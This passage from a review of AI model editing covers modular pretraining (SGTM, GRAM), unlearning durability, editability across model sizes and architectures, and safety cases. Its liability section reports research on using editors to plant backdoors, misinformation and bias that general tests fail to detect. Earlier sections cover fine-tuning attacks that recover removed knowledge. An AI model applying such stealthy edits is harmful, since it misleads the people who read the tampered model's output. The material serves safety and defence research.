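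A more promising finding was that routing also works on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and a model with two weights shows how it can happen. Suppose the correct output for a biology text is 1, and the model's output is $a + b$, where $a$ is a shared weight and $b$ is removable. Training on labelled texts has already raised $b$ to 0.9, while $a$ is still 0. An unlabelled biology text now produces an error of only 0.1. If both weights share the correction equally, $a$ rises to 0.05 and $b$ to 0.95, so deleting $b$ removes 95% of the output. With data filtering there is no $b$, so a biology text that the filter misses pushes $a$ towards 1.

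*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some neurons and attention heads in each layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | When the model makes its prediction | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights are active | Reserved weights only |
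| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights are set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights |

The second rule teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero after training does less damage.

In a test with English and Spanish stories, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

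Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to become as good at biology as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
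| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

If the most strictly filtered model stands in for one never trained on biology, the relearning ratio $D$ is 1 for SGTM and 0.14 for RMU. Part of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from the model being weaker overall, since it needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. SGTM relearned at about the same pace as a filtered model of equal general quality in the later stages of the attack.

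### GRAM

SGTM separates one subject from the rest. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic, handles several. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small removable module for each subject to every MLP block. The output of the block becomes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

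where $E_1$ is the ordinary block, which is always on, each other $E_i$ is a module, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the module is on.

When the model trains on virology text, the ordinary block and the virology module are both active. Training always updates the module, but it updates the ordinary weights on only some of the batches, half of them in the main experiment. On general text, training always updates the ordinary weights and sometimes switches on a random module too, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present.

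The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

Roland and colleagues compared five of these configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on, with separately filtered models. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. It also performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on. Fine-tuning on the removed subjects restored little of the knowledge GRAM had removed but mostly reversed an unlearning method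 called MaxEnt.

A simpler design did nearly as well as GRAM. It trains one filtered model and then teaches each dangerous subject to a separate LoRA adapter, which the developer can withhold. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on, and they worked less well when labels were missing. When half of the training text had no label, the model trained with GRAM was still as good at removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, a compute ratio of 0.60. The ratio was 0.85 with either adapters or filtering. The missing labels were random, though, and a real classifier would probably miss some kinds of dangerous text more than others.

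The team repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. The team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which the team attributes to its settings.

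The larger models also seemed harder to attack, but this result is weaker than it looks because the attacker had about half a million tokens at every model size, so the attack shrank relative to the model's training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times more text. Roland and colleagues also caution in a blog post that the compute ratio is a relative measure, and that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

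All the scores measure how well the models predict text, not whether someone could complete a dangerous task with a model's help. Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models or established whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and notes that none of the company's production models use GRAM and perhaps none ever will.

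Removable modules are most obviously useful for open-weight models, because a developer could delete them before publishing the weights. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM as a promising way to make such models safer. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can keep the modules available to approved users, but anyone who stole the complete weights would get the modules too.

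### Experts, sinks and databases

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge by data owner. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative MLP blocks and a router chooses a few for each token. Each data owner copies a public model's blocks and trains the copy on private text while the public model stays frozen. The developer then combines the trained copies as experts in one model, and can later remove an expert by deleting its blocks and its row in the router.

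The model, with eight experts and 37 billion weights in total, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a gain of 24%, although the paper's headline figure is 41%. Removing the news expert reduced the quality of generated news articles but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

Deleting an expert guarantees the removal of its data, but not of the ability the data helped train. The public model, which had trained without the news collection, still scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model. That is fine for a newspaper withdrawing its archive, but deleting an expert does little to remove dangerous knowledge if the public model can already do most of the task.

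NULLs, or natively unlearnable language models, make the divisions much finer. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Every layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are active when the model trains on it. A fact that appears in only one article tends to end up in that article's sinks, where fewer other texts interfere with it, while facts that appear in many articles end up in the shared neurons.

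Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article and left shared facts intact. The result was similar to retraining the model without the article. In a second test, a model whose Harry Potter sinks were switched off relearned the books at the same pace as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, fine-tuning restored knowledge removed with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method applied after training, within ten steps.

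In these tests, however, the sinks stayed in the model and were only inactive, so someone with the weights could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead set them to zero permanently. But the articles share the pool, and about 75,000 of them use each sink. Deleting one article this way would remove an average of 1.25 of every other article's 100 sinks, and about 55 deletions would remove half of the pool. The method therefore seems better suited to a service that the developer runs than to published weights that need frequent deletions.

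Storing facts in a database avoids the problem of shared neurons. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, put database lookups in the training text, such as a request for Napoleon's date of birth followed by the answer. Training doesn't penalise the model's errors on the answer itself, so the model learns to look up the date, with little pressure to memorise it. The researchers extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia in this way.

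| Model | Accuracy of facts in written biographies | Missing word among first five predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with database, 382 million weights | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The small model with a database came close to Llama 2, a model about 18 times its size, although Llama 2 was clearly better when only the first predicted word counted. On TOFU, Zhao and colleagues made the model forget authors by deleting their entries from the database, with no further training and no loss of general ability. A follow-up paper, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), replaces the written lookups with vectors. Its model, with 360 million weights and a database, performed about as well as GPT-4o-mini on a test of short factual questions.

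Of these designs, only the database makes correcting a fact as easy as deleting it. Max Schrems's date of birth, for example, would be a single entry. But anyone who holds the database can add entries too. The design also handles only short facts about named things, so it leaves out most of what makes a model dangerous, such as the ability to plan an experiment or find a flaw in software.

### Is dangerous knowledge separable?

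Cloud and colleagues raise the objection that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If two abilities depend on the same knowledge, removing one must harm the other, whatever the method. Roland and colleagues accept this as a limit of GRAM, and Anthropic describes it as an open problem for filtering too.

In experiments so far, filtering out one subject has somewhat weakened models in related subjects. Filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences. Filtering out Wikipedia's biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. These losses are modest, but the tests separate one subject from another, which is easier than separating beneficial from harmful knowledge within a subject. GRAM's virology text came from a biomedical archive, and its label doesn't distinguish papers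 that would help someone make a vaccine from those that would help someone make a weapon.

Labelling documents by whether they are hazardous is harder. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

GRAM partly avoids the objection by controlling who gets access to the whole subject. A vetted laboratory gets a model that knows virology, including the dangerous parts, and everyone else gets one without virology. This could work for narrow specialities, but it would be a bad tradeoff for cybersecurity, where a very large number of programmers need the same knowledge that attackers do.

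Even cleanly separated knowledge might not stay removed as models improve, because a capable model could work out some of it from general science or look it up. The open-book test shows that filtered models can already use a passage they are given. Larger GRAM models also had better absolute scores on removed subjects, which suggests that general ability makes up for some of the missing knowledge.

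Harmful behaviour seems harder still to separate. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text did not reliably make models resist attacks, and they suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies. Routing has isolated a behaviour in at least one toy case, though it is much simpler than a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach wanted and unwanted squares, and routed each behaviour to its own module. Using only the module for the wanted square worked even when the training signal revealed the type of square in just a small share of episodes.

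### Does this still count as editing?

Deleting a GRAM module is an edit, unlike data filtering, because it alters a finished model's weights to remove one kind of knowledge. GRAM and Editable Training both prepare a model for later edits. Editable Training prepares it for a type of request, such as relabelling any picture, while GRAM requires developers to name each subject before training begins.

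These designs can remove only knowledge that developers set apart in advance, which is a serious restriction for a safety measure because many faults come to light only after release. A model with modules for virology and nuclear physics has no module for a newly discovered tendency to cheat on tests, or for a false claim about Brian Hood. NULLs can remove any of six million articles, but Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that matches none of the predefined sources. None of the designs that separate weights can be added to a model already in use without substantial new training. A developer could reasonably use them for dangers known beforehand, but would still need an ordinary editor for the rest.

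## Does editability depend on a model's size, training or architecture?

Most editing results so far come from models with fewer than ten billion weights, so a developer with a different model can't assume that the same editor will work on it. Models can differ in how easily an editor makes a change, how much damage the change does and how long it lasts. These can vary independently, so a model that learns a correction from very little training may lose it just as quickly.

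### Edits on models with up to 72 billion weights

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, used fine-tuning to edit much larger models than most earlier work had. Earlier fine-tuning editors usually trained on one edit until the model had learned it and then moved on, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead made several passes through the whole set of edits, as is ordinary in fine-tuning. With 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this change alone raised the reliability of FT-M, an existing editor, from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its generality from 67.2% to 91.8%. Training on several edits at a time then reduced the damage to general ability. Their final editor, LocFT-BF, also confines training to one layer, and usually to one matrix in that layer.

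In one study, researchers made 1,000 edits to each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. Reliability was at least 98.6% at every size, and scores on general tasks stayed within five points of the unedited models' scores. But generality fell from 83.4% in the smallest model to about 78% at 14 billion weights and between 65% and 70% in the two largest. After 100,000 edits, the largest model had a reliability of 99.8% and a generality of 57.6%. Its score on general tasks was 62.5, compared with 64.8 before editing.

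Larger models were therefore about as easy to edit and suffered little damage, but their edits carried over less often to reworded questions. The training used only one question per fact, and more varied training might close some of that gap. On CounterFact, adding random text before each question raised generality in the 7-billion-weight model from 11.8% to 44.9%. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the edits survive later training on other material. The 100,000 edits also formed one training set, so a developer who received corrections one by one would have to retrain on the growing set or group the corrections into batches.

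The best layer to edit may also shift with size. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen, which has 28 layers, the researchers chose the seventh. The largest Qwen has 80, so its seventh layer is less than a tenth of the way through, where the model may still be processing the question's subject. The same relative depth would be layer $80 \times 7/28 = 20$. Editing the seventh layer and editing at the same relative depth gave similar results at 14 billion weights, but relative depth worked better at 32 billion. The results don't show which layer is best in the larger models, because the researchers never searched for it.

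The choice of layer mattered much more for the rival editing methods RLEdit, which trains a network to produce edits, and UltraEdit, which calculates them directly. The table shows their reliability after 1,000 edits.

| Editor | 7 billion weights | 14 billion, same layer numbers | 14 billion, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 37.3% | 8.9% | 30.5% |
| UltraEdit | 44.1% | 12.5% | 34.2% |
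| LocFT-BF | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Moving the edits to deeper layers recovered about three-quarters of what RLEdit lost when the model doubled in size. A tester who kept the original layer numbers would therefore overestimate how much harder the larger model is to edit. Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison gave little support to the idea that larger models suffer less damage from editing, though removing GRAM's modules worked better as models grew.

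Results differed more between model families than between model sizes. After 3,000 edits, AlphaEdit's reliability was 64.5% on Llama 3 8B, 3.3% on Mistral 7B and 2.7% on Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral and Qwen can be edited, since LocFT-BF scored about 99% on all three models. The damage from a single method also varied by model. Fine-tuning every weight lowered Mistral's general score from 44.8 to 16.1 and Llama's from 57.3 to 40.4, but left Qwen's almost unchanged at 59.1. The three models are nearly the same size, so something other than size must explain these differences.

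### Rebound after alignment training

A model's training history could affect how long a change lasts. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Their theory treats a model as a compressed copy of everything it trained on. A small amount of further training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

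$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how far the model's predictions move away from that dataset. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as alignment training, the same disturbance would move the model about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data. The derivation assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main weakness.

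In a test for rebound, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The decline then slowed.

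Three model sizes and three stages of training can suggest a trend but are too few to measure it, which Ji and colleagues leave to future work. Their explanation, that models are pulled back toward pretraining, is also uncertain. The later examples taught the unwanted behaviour directly, so larger models may have declined faster because they learn more from each example. In another experiment, moving a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning produced a lower training error than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons. But the two directions used different texts, and one set may have been easier to predict.

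Either explanation would make behavioural repairs less likely to last. If large models learn quickly from a few examples, a developer can correct them easily, but a customer who fine-tunes them can undo the correction just as easily. Elasticity would also fit Deeb and Roger's finding that facts from pretraining were easier to recover after unlearning than facts added by fine-tuning.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

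In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-weight model, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

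To find the cause, they trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. They explain this with a simplified network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. When the network learns a feature of strength $\sigma$, its error after the noise changes by at least

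$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

where $d$ is the network's width and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Suppose that $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can then lower the error by as much as 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn, and each one gives the noise something more to damage.

OLMo models with seven billion weights showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still be susceptible, because these were trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. If this ratio matters most, Llama 3 8B is much closer than the seven-billion-weight OLMo models to the point where OLMo-1B got worse.

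The number of tokens may not be the main cause, however. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which developers usually reduce toward the end of pretraining. Basic gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is stable only while the model's sharpness, meaning how strongly its error curves as the weights change, stays below about $2/\eta$. Halving the step size doubles this limit. In SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness stayed flat while the step size was constant and rose steeply once the step size fell. From that point in pretraining, SmolLM3 also forgot much more when fine-tuned.

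Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished training with a step size of zero, yet those trained for longer were more sensitive, so the amount of training may also matter. Both papers suggest that smaller steps during fine-tuning reduce the damage, although Springer and colleagues found that steps can be too small for the model to learn the new task well.

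The noise experiment suggests that an edit of a given size would do more damage to a model with longer pretraining, but neither paper tested a fact editor. A smaller edit might also be enough to change such a model's answer, so the net effect on editability is unknown.

### State-space models

Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention and none of the MLP blocks that ROME edits. Each of its layers carries information forward from earlier words in a running state and uses a gate to control how much of that information passes through. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied ROME to three matrices in each layer of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, using 2,000 CounterFact edits.

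Editing any of the three matrices worked across a range of early and middle layers. The matrix that produces a layer's output gave the best results, much as the corresponding matrix did in Pythia, a transformer of the same size. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, even though tracing had suggested that the gate was the closest counterpart to an MLP block. These scores come from CounterFact's usual lenient test, but together with Sutton and colleagues' very narrow edits to a smaller Mamba, they show that editing does not require a transformer.

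Sharma and colleagues suggest that the left-to-right order of the text explains the similarity. A model reading "Space Needle" in order can't identify the building until the last token, so that is a plausible place for it to recall facts about the building.

### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion models test that idea because they read text in both directions and fill in blanks over several steps. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that edits still worked best at the last token of the subject's name, in the early to middle layers. This was true even of LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, so left-to-right reading can't be the whole explanation.

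The best place to edit was similar in both kinds of model, but the results differed. The paper paired each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of about the same size and edited the same facts in both. The table shows the reliability of MEMIT edits for new answers of different lengths, with 200 facts at each length.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | LLaDA, corrected method | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B | Dream, corrected method |
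|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The original method prepared each edit with the whole answer blank. Once the model has filled in "Inter", the answer is no longer blank, and the model may fail to add "Miami". The corrected method also prepares edits using partly completed answers. It takes more optimization steps too, but those steps alone raised LLaDA's score for four-token answers only from 27% to 39%.

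About 98% of CounterFact's new answers are a single token in LLaDA's tokenizer, so the two kinds of model would have looked almost equally editable on this standard benchmark.

The paper also warns against comparing RippleEdits scores from different sets of successful edits. With the original method, 18 of 100 edits to LLaDA worked, and the model scored 0.33 on logical generalization. With the corrected method, 58 worked and the score was 0.14. Both methods scored 0.33 on the nine edits that had relevant questions and worked under both, so the lower average doesn't show that the correction made propagation worse. The average fell because the corrected method also succeeded on harder edits. The same problem affects comparisons between models, because 99 of the edits worked on Qwen and only 44 on Llama.

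### Mixture-of-experts models

*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models that, like FlexOlmo, use a mixture of experts. Editors like ROME rely on the same matrix processing the subject every time, but in these models a reworded question may reach different experts. An edit in one layer could also change the router's choices in later ones. The paper's method calculates an update for each expert in turn and uses AlphaEdit's projection to protect other facts. *MoEEdit* (2026), another editor for these models, is designed to keep the routing stable.

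Yang and colleagues avoided the routing problem by editing a shared expert, which processes every token, in a small Qwen model. After 1,000 edits, reliability was 96.3% and generality 40.7%, while the general score fell from 47.1 to 45.6. This shows that at least one model with experts can be edited, but not whether the design makes editing harder, because there was no comparable model without experts.

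### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair comparison changes only one feature of the model and gives the editor an equal chance on each version. The table shows how closely the main experiments meet this standard.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion weights | Model family, editor and facts | No search for the best layer in larger models; probably less training per weight |
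| OLMo-1B at different stages | Model and fine-tuning data | The learning rate fell as training went on |
| Springer and colleagues' small models | Design and type of learning-rate schedule | Longer runs took more small steps |
| Mamba and Pythia | Size, editor and facts | Differences in training; lenient scoring |
| Diffusion and left-to-right pairs | Approximate size and facts | Editor settings copied from the left-to-right models |

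The diffusion experiments are the fairest test of architecture because the researchers searched for the best layers in each model separately. Default layers did not transfer reliably. Although Dream started from Qwen's weights, the best range was layers 4 to 7 in Dream and 7 to 10 in Qwen.

Even for one model, the best layer to edit depends on the editor and the researchers' goal. For Llama 3 8B, the diffusion paper chose layers 1 to 4 for MEMIT because they gave the best reliability and generality, while Yang and colleagues chose layer 22 for fine-tuning because they prioritized general ability. An editor developed on a few small models can therefore do badly on a new model because its settings don't suit that model. This may be why AlphaEdit collapsed on Mistral and Qwen, since Yang and colleagues changed only the batch size from its published settings.

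None of these comparisons includes a frontier model. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024 and does not use a mixture of experts. Chen and colleagues repaired only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so their work does not show how editability changes with size or design. The published trends are too weak to extrapolate, so a frontier developer would have to tune the editor for its own model and measure ease, damage and durability directly.

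## Should editability count in a safety case?

A developer that has measured these properties on its own model still has to show what they mean for safety. Many industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). It spread after a series of accidents led critics to doubt that design rules alone made companies examine the safety of a whole system.

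### From claim to evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and which later changes would require an updated case.

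*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. A developer can argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it from causing one (control), that it reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser considers it safe (deference).

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks.

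1. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. A narrower claim is that it can't help a technically minded amateur attack critical infrastructure as well as a trainee security specialist could.
3. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer substitutes a claim about exercises in which the model must find and exploit planted flaws.
4. The evidence is the model's scores, along with records showing that the testers tried hard to get the best out of it.

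Each step depends on a further assumption, for example that the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also records "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

Editability could enter such an argument in three roles, each of which needs different evidence.

| Role | What the developer claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The dangerous ability is gone | Serious attempts to recover it, compared with attempts to teach it to a model that never had it |
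| Repair | The developer can fix a flaw found after release in time, without breaking what testers have already checked | Timed drills on faults that someone else chose, followed by repeats of the earlier tests |
| Liability | Other people's ability to edit the model does not create an unacceptable risk | Security of the weights, trial attacks and a way for users to verify their copy |

### Removal

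For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues require that the model fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning on them. It must also keep failing throughout its use, even as it learns or people modify it. A low WMDP score after unlearning falls well short of this standard, since training on a few examples has often restored the knowledge. Data filtering and deleting a removable module come closer, at least in the small models tested so far.

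Clymer and colleagues treat unlearning as a control argument instead. The developer erases dangerous facts, regularly fine-tunes the model on related questions to see whether it has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. Clymer and colleagues rate this approach as fairly practical but weak to moderate in strength. Many harmful strategies, such as persuading people to help, require no particular fact, and removing the skills behind them might damage the model's general reasoning.

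A control argument also depends on the weights being secure. A developer could therefore have a reasonable safety case for an unlearned model on its own servers that would no longer hold if the developer published the weights.

### What 300 failed attacks would show

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to recover a removed ability and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

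$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The testers can therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. Dividing three by the number of failures gives a quick approximation of this bound.

This bound covers only attacks like those the testers tried. If the 300 attempts consisted of ten methods with 30 settings each, they would provide strong evidence about those ten methods but much weaker evidence about an eleventh. Treating each method as a single observation raises the bound to $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%, and even that assumes the testers picked their ten methods at random from everything an attacker might use. Or suppose the tests represent 90% of the attacks people will make, and nothing is known about the other 10%. The overall success rate could then be as high as $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%$, and another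 thousand runs of the same methods would hardly change that figure.

A 1% success rate is also too high if many people can try. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough, because the successful attacker can share the restored model. To show that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 consecutive failures.

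The probability of a catastrophe depends not only on these figures but also on how many people try, whether the recovered knowledge is what they lack, and what other obstacles they face. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold for cyber risk because they don't think anyone can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical one.

Testers can make 300 failed attacks more convincing by running the same attacks on a model unlearned with an ordinary method such as RMU. If the attacks fail there too, they are probably too weak to prove anything. Goemans and colleagues note that a hostile state might have better training data than the testers, and suggest conservative thresholds to allow for this. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of each task to see how far the model is from being able to do the dangerous one. If the model can't do the easier version even after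 an attack, there is a wider margin of safety against attacks that nobody tried.

### Repair

Testers can't foresee every danger, so for new kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer's ability to respond. They support this with evidence that the developer monitors the model's use, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline quickly. They also list two defeaters: harm could happen faster than the developer can react, and a company has strong incentives not to shut down its product.

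A reliable editor could help with the second problem, because a company is more likely to correct a model than to withdraw it. But a high score on a benchmark of factual edits would be poor evidence that the company can correct a newly discovered fault. A drill would be better evidence. An outside group could choose several kinds of fault, such as a false accusation, a dangerous answer and a tendency to cheat on certain tasks, and reveal them one at a time. The group would measure the time from when the developer received each report to when a corrected version was in service and had passed the earlier tests again.

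Testing would probably take most of that time because it is much slower than editing. The drill should also check whether each repair survives the developer's next round of training.

If a developer passed all 50 drills, the same calculation as before would put its success rate at 94% or higher, again only for faults like those in the drills. The most informative faults to include would be behavioural ones without an existing benchmark, because the automated repairs described earlier all relied on benchmarks.

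A developer would also have to show that editing adds protection beyond filters, rollback and shutting the model down. These safeguards limit the harm from a failed edit when the developer hosts the model, but they don't work for an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old one. Repair is therefore useful mainly in the safety case for a hosted model, while the case for an open-weight model depends much more on what the developer removed before release.

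### Liability

The same methods can sabotage a model. Youssef and colleagues review research that used editing to plant backdoors, insert misinformation, increase bias and weaken refusals. They consider people who never use the model themselves the most vulnerable, such as readers of an article that a journalist improved with a tampered model. These readers may not know that a model was involved, and someone who notices an error is likely to blame ordinary AI unreliability.

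Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. One is that edits damage models too much to be useful to an attacker, but newer methods do less damage. Another is that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT. The researchers reply that some journalists and privacy-conscious organisations prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could tamper with a closed model.

The last objection is that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. The reply is that an edit can be narrow enough to escape tests designed to find broad patterns. This is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from editing. A saboteur could also use ordinary fine-tuning, so a safety case should count only the risk that easier editing adds.

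In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects in five models with seven or eight billion weights. They compared ROME, fine-tuning one layer, and placing false statements in the prompt. ROME inserted everyday misinformation, such as a false claim about vaccines, in 45% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. They conclude that specialist falsehoods are harder to insert, but with ROME that was true of only three of the five models when the question used the standard wording.

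Inserting a single biased sentence also affected answers to unrelated questions. In Llama 3 8B, using ROME to insert one gender stereotype raised the share of biased answers about gender from 63.8% to 86.4%, averaged over five such edits. The share of biased answers about race also rose, from 29.6% to 51.1%, but answers about disability hardly changed.

General tests did not reveal the edits. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 62.4% before editing, 61.1% after a misinformation edit and 62.0% after a bias edit. It fell further, to 59.9%, after an edit that corrected an error, so the test could not distinguish the harmful edits from the corrective one. The study's arithmetic test is less informative because the unedited model scored 99.6%, about 20 points above the figure Meta published for that model.

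The researchers describe the attacks as highly stealthy. This seems right for misinformation, since a tester would have to ask about the particular claim. It is less convincing for bias, because scores on their own fairness test rose by more than 20 points. A developer or hosting site that ran such a test on every uploaded model would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

Defences remain limited. According to Youssef and colleagues, classifiers can detect many locate-then-edit changes from a model's activations, but they do worse on edits by learned editors, especially when the test facts differ from the training facts. The masks described earlier can reverse many ROME and MEMIT edits. To check that a model is an exact copy of a published one, a user can compare its checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the one the developer published. This doesn't help with the many models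 that someone has openly modified, because their checksums will differ anyway. Youssef and colleagues want hosting sites to start verifying that a modified model is the result of the training its publisher describes.

### Does an edit void the earlier evaluations?

Strictly speaking, safety test results apply only to the weights that were tested, and after an edit the developer is offering different weights. The evidence on side effects supports this strict view, since even harmless factual edits can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

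If every edit required a completely new safety case, developers would have reason to leave faults in place. A company that knew its model was falsely accusing someone might use a crude filter on the person's name rather than run months of new tests. Filters and system prompts also change how a model behaves, so a rule that covered only weight edits would push developers towards the less precise remedy without making users safer.

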